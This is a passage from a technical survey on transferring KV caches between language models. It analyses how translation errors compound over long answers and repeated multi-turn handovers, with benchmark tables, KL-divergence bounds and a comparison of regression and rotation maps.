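Interactive correction reduces the growth to linear. In DAgger, a method Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, the learner acts for itself and the expert then labels the situations the learner reached, so the learner also trains on what to do after its own mistakes. The bound becomes proportional to εT, multiplied by a factor for how much one mistake can increase the total loss if the expert takes over afterwards.

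Most of the cache translators described so far train without such correction. In KV-Lingo's self-distillation, for example, the target predicts a fixed continuation from the translated cache and never continues text it wrote from that cache. The quadratic bound applies to this kind of training, but it describes the worst case and does not predict what a language model will do.

### Where the premises fail

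One version of LeCun's formula is always true. Let e₁ be the probability that the first token makes a correct answer impossible, e₂ the same probability for the second token if the first did not, and so on. Then

P(correct) = (1 − e₁)·(1 − e₂)·…·(1 − eₙ)

The dispute is about how large these probabilities are and whether they stay constant. This definition excludes mistakes that the model can still correct.

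*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov and colleagues, 2025) argues that errors are concentrated in the 5% to 10% of tokens that decide the direction of the answer, and that the rest are increasingly predictable. If only 50 tokens in a 1,000-token answer each have a 1% chance of error, the whole answer is correct 61% of the time, compared with 0.004% if every token carried that risk. The probability of a correct answer still decays exponentially with the number of decisive tokens, so a solution with ten times as many would succeed less than 1% of the time.

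If an answer can recover from errors, the probability that it is off track levels off below 100%. Suppose that at each token, an answer on the right track goes wrong with probability e, and one that has gone wrong recovers with probability r. The probability of being off track then follows the earlier recursion, with a = 1 − e − r. With e = 0.01 and r = 0.1, it levels off at about 9%. LeCun's formula is the special case r = 0, in which the probability rises towards 100%.

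Some evidence suggests that models recover from their errors. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared how language models continued human-written and machine-written openings. If exposure bias were serious, the human-written openings should have led to much better continuations, but the difference was small. However, the task was open-ended writing, where a model can continue plausibly from almost anything, and it is harder to recover from a wrong number in a calculation.

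Foster, Block and Misra (2024) challenge the quadratic bound in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* The older analysis multiplies an error rate per step by the length. Foster and colleagues instead measure how far the learner's distribution over whole sequences is from the expert's. Ordinary next-token training controls this distance directly because it minimises the sum of the losses over a sequence. They show that the number of training sequences needed does not grow with length if the total reward stays within a fixed range, as when an answer is either right or wrong, and the complexity of the set of possible learners does not grow with length. The second condition can hold if the same weights are used at every step.

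This result shows that errors do not have to compound, but not that a cache translator avoids this. The basic analysis assumes that the learner can match the expert exactly, so that more data can shrink the total error towards zero, but there may be no linear map that translates a cache perfectly. When Kvedaras and Rasymas translated from Kimi-VL to Kimi-Linear, the divergence was 0.082 nats per token after 2,000 training steps and 0.083 after 5,000. If some error remains at every token however long the translator is trained, the total error grows with the length of the generation.

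#### Worse after a mistake

Other experiments support the pessimists. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gave models a long but very simple task of looking up numbers in a supplied table and keeping a running total. The models had the plan and the knowledge they needed, yet their accuracy per step fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues then edited the history to contain more or fewer wrong answers. The more errors the history contained, the more likely the model was to make another, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger models also showed this effect, but models that reasoned before each answer mostly did not.

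*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) found a related effect within single answers. Models that began with a wrong "yes" or "no" then generated false claims to support it. GPT-4 identified 87% of those claims as wrong when shown them separately, so most of them came from the earlier mistake rather than a lack of knowledge.

Self-conditioning makes errors cluster, so the average error rate overstates how many answers go wrong if errors are assumed to be independent. Suppose that 1% of tokens are errors and each answer is 100 tokens long. If the errors are independent, 37% of answers contain none. If they come in runs of ten, about 90% contain none, because the same number of errors falls in fewer answers. Self-conditioning still harms the answers that contain a mistake, since more errors tend to follow it.

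### Small divergences add up

For a translated cache, the KL divergence gives a more exact account of accumulation than an error rate does. Let P be the target's distribution over whole texts of n tokens with its native cache, and Q its distribution with the translated one. The chain rule for KL divergence states that

KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ E[ KL( p(· | y₁…yᵢ₋₁) ‖ q(· | y₁…yᵢ₋₁) ) ]

where p and q are the two distributions for the next token, and the average E runs over openings y₁…yᵢ₋₁ drawn from P. The divergence of the whole text is the sum of the divergences at each token.

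Kvedaras and Rasymas's best translators, between Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8, had a divergence of 0.016 nats per token, which adds up to 1.6 nats over 100 tokens. A text that the target would write from its native cache is then typically about a fifth as probable with the translated cache, since e^−1.6 is 0.20. Over 1,000 tokens the divergence adds up to 16 nats, and the text is about nine million times less probable. Even an excellent translation will therefore seldom reproduce a long text word for word when the target samples its tokens.

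The final answer can still be right when the texts diverge. Suppose the target writes "The code is 7314" 90% of the time and "It's 7314" 10% of the time, and the translated cache reverses these proportions. The divergence between the texts is 1.76 nats, but the code is correct every time. The divergence between two distributions of final answers never exceeds the divergence between the distributions of texts that contain them, and it can be zero.

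A small sum does guarantee that P and Q behave similarly. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any outcome, such as a correct answer, differs between P and Q by at most √(KL/2). A sum of 0.02 nats therefore limits the change in accuracy to 10 percentage points, but a sum of 1.6 nats limits it only to 89 points, which is too loose to be useful. To guarantee a change of at most 10 points over 1,000 tokens, a translator would need a divergence of 0.00002 nats per token, 800 times less than the best translators have achieved.

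The figure of 1.6 nats is an estimate. The chain rule requires the divergence to be measured on openings that the target has written from its native cache, but Kvedaras and Rasymas measured it on conversations from a dataset, so the target's own text could give a higher or lower value. The divergence also probably varies from token to token. For the same pair, the divergence at the first token of answers to CoQA's reading questions was 0.24 nats with the fitted states and 0.73 with plainly copied ones. The copied states also made many answers begin with a space, which adds to the divergence without making an answer wrong.

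### Multiple choice against written solutions

If errors compound, a translated cache should do more harm when the target has to write a long solution than when it only has to choose an option. Some of Heo and colleagues' results fit this well. In the transfer from Llama 3.1 8B to 70B, the target retained 94% of its accuracy on HellaSwag but only 18% on the mathematics problems of GSM8K. In the transfer from Qwen3 14B to 32B, it retained 98% on HellaSwag and 96% on GSM8K. If a solution takes 100 tokens, LeCun's formula gives an extra error per token of 1.7% for the Llama pair and 0.05% for the Qwen pair. A modest difference between two translators would then become a large one over a whole solution.

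However, the tests differ in more than length. Guessing scores 25% on HellaSwag and about zero on GSM8K, which makes retention on HellaSwag look higher, so the table gives retention above chance, in percent. It also includes MMLU. On both HellaSwag and MMLU, Heo and colleagues compared the probabilities the target gave to the answer options, so the target didn't generate any text.

| Source → target | HellaSwag | MMLU | GSM8K |
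|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B → 32B | 96.6 | 92.9 | 95.6 |
| Qwen3 8B → 32B | 93.1 | 83.5 | 68.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B → 70B | 92.1 | 60.9 | 18.2 |
| Ministral 3B → 8B | 90.1 | 53.4 | 36.6 |
| Ministral 3B → 14B | 53.2 | −0.5 | 3.2 |
| Ministral 8B → 14B | 39.6 | 0.5 | 1.6 |

The Llama pair drops 74 points between HellaSwag and GSM8K, but 31 of those points are already lost on MMLU, where the model generates no text in which errors could build up. For Ministral 3B → 8B, 37 of the 54 points are already lost on MMLU. HellaSwag seems unusually forgiving, perhaps because a rough idea of the passage is enough to pick the sensible ending.

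Heo's experiment with RoPE supports this. Leaving out the target's rotation of the keys lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy to chance on MMLU and from 91.0% to 4.2% on GSM8K, but only from 80.7% to 75.4% on HellaSwag. A fault in the prompt's cache can therefore ruin accuracy on GSM8K and on MMLU, which involves no generation, while lowering it only slightly on HellaSwag.

GSM8K is also harder in ways unrelated to the length of the answer. The target model has to copy exact numbers from the problem, and one misread digit is enough to make the answer wrong. The GSM8K prompts also contained eight worked examples, all passed through the translator, while the HellaSwag prompts had none. Heo and colleagues chose the number of source layers using multiple-choice tests, without GSM8K. That probably matters little, since when they left out one of the multiple-choice tests in the same way, the score on that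 test fell by at most 2.5 points.

#### Other pairs of models

Kvedaras and Rasymas found a much smaller gap between the two kinds of test. In the transfer from Kimi-VL to Kimi-Linear, accuracy fell by 5.0 points on the multiple-choice questions of ARC-Challenge and by 7.5 points on GSM8K, where solutions could run to 512 tokens. After correction for guessing, the target retained 92% of the accuracy on both. It did so on GSM8K even though the divergence of 0.082 nats per token, if it also held for these problems, would add up to more than 8 nats over a 100-token solution.

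With a cache translated from Qwen3.5, Qwen3.8 solved 86.5% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 83.0% with its own cache. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0 to 7.5 points. Kvedaras and Rasymas also let Qwen3.8 write out its reasoning before answering CoQA questions. Its F1 score was 0.755 with the translated cache and 0.753 with its own, and it finished its reasoning every time. The CoQA test had only 100 questions, and neither test used problems that need thousands of tokens.

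Results for transfers between model families are mixed. One can calculate retention above chance on MMLU and GSM8K for six transfer directions from the scores Yun and colleagues report for their HeteroFold method. Retention is 82% on both benchmarks from Qwen3 4B to Ministral 3 14B. The gap between the benchmarks is largest, at 27 and 38 points, in the two directions where Llama 3.1 8B is the target, and is at most 11 points in the other four. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on the target, either because some models write longer solutions or because a faulty cache misleads some more easily.

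*On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (Shen et al.) tests KV-Lingo with a small and a very large source model and Qwen3-1.7B as the target. The table shows the target's accuracy in percent. The target chose an option directly on ARC-Challenge and wrote out its reasoning on the other three tests.

| Cache from | ARC-Challenge | Chemistry | GSM8K | MATH500 |
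|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 74.2 | 41.4 | 80.9 | 73.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.7 | 40.5 | 78.4 | 69.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 91.2 | 41.0 | 17.1 | 12.0 |

With the 235B source, the target did best on ARC-Challenge and failed almost completely at mathematics, as expected if errors compound. But the same pair lost almost nothing on chemistry, where the target was allowed to write as much as on GSM8K. The chemistry questions are multiple choice, so guessing may hide some of the damage. With the 8B source, the target retained 97% on GSM8K and 95% on MATH500, although MATH500 allowed solutions twice as long.

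Shen's group suspect that the initial linear fit aligns two models of such different sizes poorly. Another of their comparisons also points to the prompt's cache. Using a version of PLatour trained on written solutions, they either added the 235B model's information to the target's own reading of the problem or replaced that reading with it. Adding gave 85.6% on GSM8K and replacing gave 41.4%, but the two differed by less than two points on ARC-Challenge. Adding may do so much better on long solutions because a target that keeps its own reading can still look up the exact numbers as it writes.

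### Answers of thousands of tokens

PLatour has produced the longest answers of any system discussed here. Shen and colleagues allowed it up to 16,384 tokens per answer during training on mathematics and coding, and up to 32,768 on competition mathematics. With a 35-billion-parameter source, the Qwen3.5-4B target solved 74.6% of the AIME problems, compared with 59.1% alone. Changing the prompt's states once, before the answer begins, evidently need not ruin even an answer this long.

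But this is weak evidence about translation error. PLatour's target also reads the prompt, and in the controls described earlier, its gain in mathematics hardly depended on what the source had read. Training also rewards complete answers that the target writes from the altered states, so a bridge that made long answers incoherent would earn no reward.

The target's results without a bridge do not fit LeCun's formula, which assumes a fixed error rate per token. The target's solutions averaged about 1,500 tokens on MATH500 and 7,700 on AIME. In one set of tests it scored 85.7% on MATH500, which would correspond to about one fatal error every 10,000 tokens. At that rate, only about 45% of the longer AIME solutions should have been correct. The target solved 58.6% of the AIME problems, even though they are harder than those in MATH500. This is probably because it uses many of the extra tokens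 to work through steps and check them.

Shen's group also provide an indirect test of exposure bias. They trained the bridge from Qwen3-30B to Qwen3-4B in three ways and measured accuracy on MATH500:

| Training | Text the target trains on | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (target alone) | – | 84.6 |
| Imitating written solutions | The source's | 83.6 |
| On-policy distillation | Its own | 83.2 |
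| Rewards for correct answers | Its own | 88.1 |

Exposure bias cannot be the main reason why the imitating bridge failed, even though rewards, which train the target on its own text, did better than imitation. On-policy distillation also trains the target on its own text, and it did no better than imitation. In this method, a stronger model supplies the probabilities the target should have given at each token, much as the expert does in DAgger. Shen and colleagues think that a small model cannot closely match a large model's predictions, whatever text it trains on, and does better when it can reach the right answer in a different way.

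### The missing curve

A direct test would plot the quality of free-running answers against their length, once with the native cache and once with the translated one. None of the transfer studies discussed here includes such a plot.

*CacheBridge* measured how a single transfer affected the rest of a conversation. The target model received a translated cache at one of the first ten turns of a CoQA conversation and was then scored on all the turns that followed. On four of five model pairs, it kept between 86% and 99% of the quality it had after reading the history itself. The inherited error was evidently tolerable over several more turns, but CoQA answers are only a few words long, and the target starts afresh with each question.

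Other published figures cover prompt length rather than answer length. Li and colleagues found that accuracy with a translated cache fell from 40.7% for prompts of 8,000 to 16,000 tokens to 32.6% for prompts of up to 32,000. Longer prompts are also harder with a native cache, and the figures do not separate this effect from any increase in translation error.

An experiment could also show whether errors late in an answer come from the translated cache or from mistakes already in the text. After the target has written 500 tokens from a translated cache, a researcher could replace the prompt's entries with native ones and let it continue. If the rest of the answer were as good as usual, the translated entries would have been the problem. If it stayed bad, the cause would be the text already written, which a better cache could not correct at that stage. Kvedaras and Rasymas made this kind of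 swap between layers, but nobody appears to have tried it partway through an answer.

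## Translating what has already been translated

The translations described so far happen once, and the target model then continues without the source model. But a service may switch between two models many times in one conversation. The cache can then contain entries that were already translated at an earlier switch, and translating them again adds more error.

### Three ways to hand over a conversation

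Suppose Qwen3-8B answers turns 1, 3 and 5 of a conversation, Qwen3-4B answers turns 2 and 4, and the user mentions the access code 7314 in turn 1. At the first switch, a translator converts the 8B model's cache of turn 1 for the 4B model. The methods differ from this point on.

Naive re-translation converts the whole history at every switch. At turn 3, the translator converts the 4B model's entire cache back, including the entries for turn 1 that came from the 8B model. The 8B model computed its own entries for "7314" in turn 1, but it now uses a version that has passed through two maps. By turn 5, that version has passed through four. The advantage is that the service only needs to keep the cache of the model that answered last.

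In segment-wise transfer, each model keeps its own cache between its turns and receives only the part of the conversation it did not process, so no entry is translated twice. At turn 3, for example, the 8B model still has its original entries for turn 1, and the translator adds only those for turn 2.

In a refresh, the model about to answer reads the history itself instead of receiving a translation. This is done only occasionally, at chosen switches between models. With a refresh after turn 4, the 8B model would answer turn 5 using only cache entries it had computed itself.

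The table counts how many maps the entries for turn 1 have passed through when each model answers.

| Turn | Answering model | Naive | Segment-wise | Segment-wise, refresh after turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8B | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4B | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 8B | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns are the same for turn 1. The refresh changes turns 2 and 4, which the 8B model would otherwise hold in translated form at turn 5.

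Segment-wise transfer does not completely stop errors from spreading. The 4B model attends to the translated entries for turn 1 while it computes its own entries for turn 2, so some of the translation error enters the turn 2 entries. Another map then translates these entries for the 8B model.

### Five turns with switches in both directions

KV-Lingo introduced segment-wise transfer. According to Kvedaras and Rasymas, it originally found that translating each segment once matches the quality of a full re-read, while quality collapses with naive re-translation.

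Their replication in November 2026 used Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B on 100 dialogues from CoQA, with five alternating turns each. Segment-wise transfer had a mean F1 of 0.621 over the five turns, compared with 0.650 when each model re-read the whole history. With naive re-translation, F1 had fallen to 0.283 by turn 5. The same two maps had worked well in single transfers, so a good result after one translation is weak evidence of a good result after four.

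Kvedaras and Rasymas then ran the test on their two pairs of hybrid models, with 50 dialogues per pair. Kimi-VL and Qwen3.5 answered the odd turns, and Kimi-Linear and Qwen3.8 answered the even ones. The table shows F1 scores.

| Models and method | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi, full re-read | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.660 |
| Kimi, segment-wise | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.588 |
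| Kimi, naive | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.481 |
| Qwen, full re-read | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.700 |
| Qwen, segment-wise | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.695 |
| Qwen, naive | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.651 |

The naive and segment-wise scores are identical at turn 2 because nothing has been translated twice yet. They differ from turn 3 onwards.

In the Kimi pair, only 26% of Kimi-VL's answers at turn 5 contained the correct answer under naive re-translation, compared with 68% under segment-wise transfer and 70% after a full re-read. Segment-wise transfer also had a lower F1 score than the full re-read, but its answers contained the correct one just as often over the five turns. These answers were longer, especially Kimi-Linear's, which averaged almost nine tokens instead of five or six.

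The error did not build up under segment-wise transfer either. The KL divergence at the first token of Kimi-Linear's answers fell from 1.62 nats at turn 2 to 0.90 at turn 4, while under naive re-translation it rose to 2.35.

The Qwen pair degraded only mildly. Naive re-translation lowered F1 by 0.12 at turn 5, but the outputs contained the correct answer as often as they did under segment-wise transfer.

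The difference is probably due to the quality of the maps. The sum of the divergences of a pair's two maps roughly indicates how much error one round trip adds. It is 0.110 nats for the Kimi pair and 0.095 for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, and both pairs collapsed, but it is only 0.032 for Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8. Three pairs are too few to locate a threshold, and all the multi-turn runs used a single random seed.

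The maps' training may also contribute. Kvedaras and Rasymas trained them on caches that the source model had built by processing text directly. On the second pass, a map receives a cache produced by another map, a kind of input it was not trained on. This resembles exposure bias, except that the unfamiliar input is a translated cache rather than the model's own text. Training the maps partly on translated caches might reduce the problem.

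Naive re-translation took about as long as segment-wise transfer in these short dialogues. Over the five turns, updating the Kimi models' caches took 46 ms with naive re-translation, 47 ms with segment-wise transfer and 950 ms with full re-reads. For the Qwen pair, it took 31 ms with either kind of translation and 201 ms with re-reads. However, segment-wise transfer requires the service to store each model's cache while the other model is answering.

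#### Recurrent states

A recurrent state cannot be divided into segments, because it combines everything the model has read. For Kimi-Linear, the translator predicts the inputs for the missed segment, and the model continues its own recurrence over them. For the Qwen pair, the receiving model continues from a corrected copy of the other model's whole state at each switch. The state's information about turn 1 therefore passes through a map at every switch, even under segment-wise transfer. The Qwen pair still matched full re-reads, so repeated mapping can be harmless if each map changes the state only slightly.

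#### When a refresh helps

Refreshing the cache after turn 4 made no measurable difference at turn 5 for either pair. Kimi-VL scored 0.59 with the refresh and 0.60 without it, compared with 0.65 when both models had re-read the history at every switch. A fresh cache cannot change the answers already in the conversation, and the long answers Kimi-Linear wrote from translated caches may have influenced the style of the next answer.

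Refreshing did help the Kimi pair in a longer test of 20 ten-turn dialogues, raising mean F1 from 0.536 to 0.571, with the gain coming in turns 6 to 10. With refreshing, cache updates took about 1.0 second in total, compared with 0.1 seconds for segment-wise transfer alone and 2.4 seconds for full re-reads. The sample is small, but a re-read every few turns looks like a reasonable compromise for long conversations.

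### Why a test in one direction looks stable

The ten-turn test translated in only one direction. Kimi-VL always read the history itself, so every translation began from a native cache. Kvedaras and Rasymas point out that such a test cannot show the collapse, because it never translates a cache that has already been translated. Similarly, if the 8B model in the earlier example re-read the conversation before each hand-over, the count for turn 1 would never rise above one, however long the conversation lasted.

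The most reassuring multi-turn result comes from Heo and colleagues, who tested their closed-form maps between Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B on 100 CoQA conversations of about 15 turns. They measured drift over the first ten turns, defining it as the gap between the target model's F1 with its own cache and its F1 with a translated one. From 14B to 32B, the gap widened by 1.7 points between turn 1 and turn 10, because the 32B model's score rose with its own cache but held steady with translated ones. From 32B to 14B, the gap grew by 0.33 points per turn, or about three points over the ten turns.

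They call the method stable across multi-turn hand-offs but caution that the second kind of drift would add up over very long sessions. If it continued at the same rate, it would reach 33 points after 100 turns.

Heo and colleagues describe a conversation that alternates between the two models, but they report each direction separately and do not say whether they ever mapped entries that had already been mapped. The slow drift suggests that they did not. Their maps were not trained on the target's output, yet they still worked after ten turns, while the distilled maps between Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B had failed by turn 5 under naive re-translation. The models differ, so the comparison is only suggestive. If each translation did start from a native cache, the result supports segment-wise transfer, or a service that switches models only once, but does not test repeated translation.

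### A discussion among ten agents

Lee and colleagues used their Mixture-of-Translators (MoT) in a longer chain of hand-offs. Ten agents, alternating between Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B, discussed yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA. Each agent could see the discussion so far and either agree with the current solution or revise it. A discussion could last up to 20 turns of up to 256 tokens each, and more than 66% of the agents had to agree to reach a decision.

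With MoT, the first agent acted as a hub and kept its cache. The other agents deleted theirs after handing over, and each later agent rebuilt the discussion from a translated cache routed through the hub. If the hub's cache is not rewritten, each contribution is translated at most twice, into the hub's format and back out of it, however many agents take part.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Valid turns per discussion | Cache memory per 1,000 tokens (GiB) |
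|---|---|---|---|
| MoT | 70 | 12.95 | 0.235 |
| Interlat | 65 | 12.10 | 0.686 |
| Shared space | 0 | 3.80 | 0.634 |
| C2C-style projection | 0 | 3.50 | 0.631 |

The discussions with MoT did not break down, although the other experiments collapsed at turn 5. This may be because with MoT the target still computes most of its layers itself, so every hand-off includes a partial refresh.

The accuracy figures are also weak evidence. On the 20-question test, MoT answered 14 correctly and Interlat 13. Random guessing would get at least 14 right about 6% of the time. The agents did not read the discussion as text in any run, so the comparison cannot show how much repeated translation reduced accuracy. The memory figures partly reflect the rule for deleting caches, which Lee and colleagues applied only to MoT, while the other methods kept every agent's cache.

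### Chains of rotations

Plato's Key moved single hidden states between models by rotation. In that work, by contrast, a chain of maps kept 99% of the accuracy of direct transfer.

One possible explanation, which the experiments did not test, comes from the mathematics of the two kinds of map. Suppose we take one number from each model's state, scale both to have a variance of 1, and find that their correlation is 0.8. Least squares then predicts either number by multiplying the other by 0.8. This explains 0.8² = 64% of the variance, about as much as the linear maps explained for cached values between Qwen3 models. Each further translation multiplies by 0.8 again, so four translations leave 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41 of the original number. A rotation does not shrink what it maps, and in this one-dimensional case it passes the number on unchanged.

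The table compares the result with the receiving model's native state. Error is the mean squared error divided by the variance.

| Translations | Receiving model | Size left, regression | Error, regression | Size left, rotation | Error, rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Second | 0.80 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 2 | First | 0.64 | 0.13 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Second | 0.51 | 0.44 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 4 | First | 0.41 | 0.35 | 1 | 0 |

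Regression is slightly better for a single translation, which is what least squares optimises. From the second translation on, the rotation is better, and its error does not grow.

The same holds with more dimensions. The Procrustes rotation UVᵀ comes from the matrix M = U·D·Vᵀ. Swapping the two models transposes M, so the map back is VUᵀ, which exactly undoes the first rotation. The scale factor becomes 1/s and also cancels. A round trip therefore returns the original state if both maps are fitted on the same texts and the two states have the same number of dimensions. In a chain through a third model, the rotations do not cancel, but their product is still a rotation, so it does not shrink the state.

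In practice, a regression shrinks badly predicted directions much more than well predicted ones, so rescaling the whole result by one factor cannot undo the shrinkage. If the regression multiplies one direction by 0.95 and another by 0.5, four translations leave 81% of the first and 6% of the second. A repeatedly translated state could keep the general topic of a passage but lose the detail that separates "7314" from "7341".

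This is only a rough explanation of the collapse, because distillation changes the maps after the regression, so they may not shrink states in the same way, and because the maps for Kimi-Linear also take token embeddings as input.

The 99% also comes from a much easier task, since Plato's Key replaced a single state rather than a whole cache. Running the five-turn test on the same pair of models, with rotations instead of regressions, would show whether the choice of map causes the difference.
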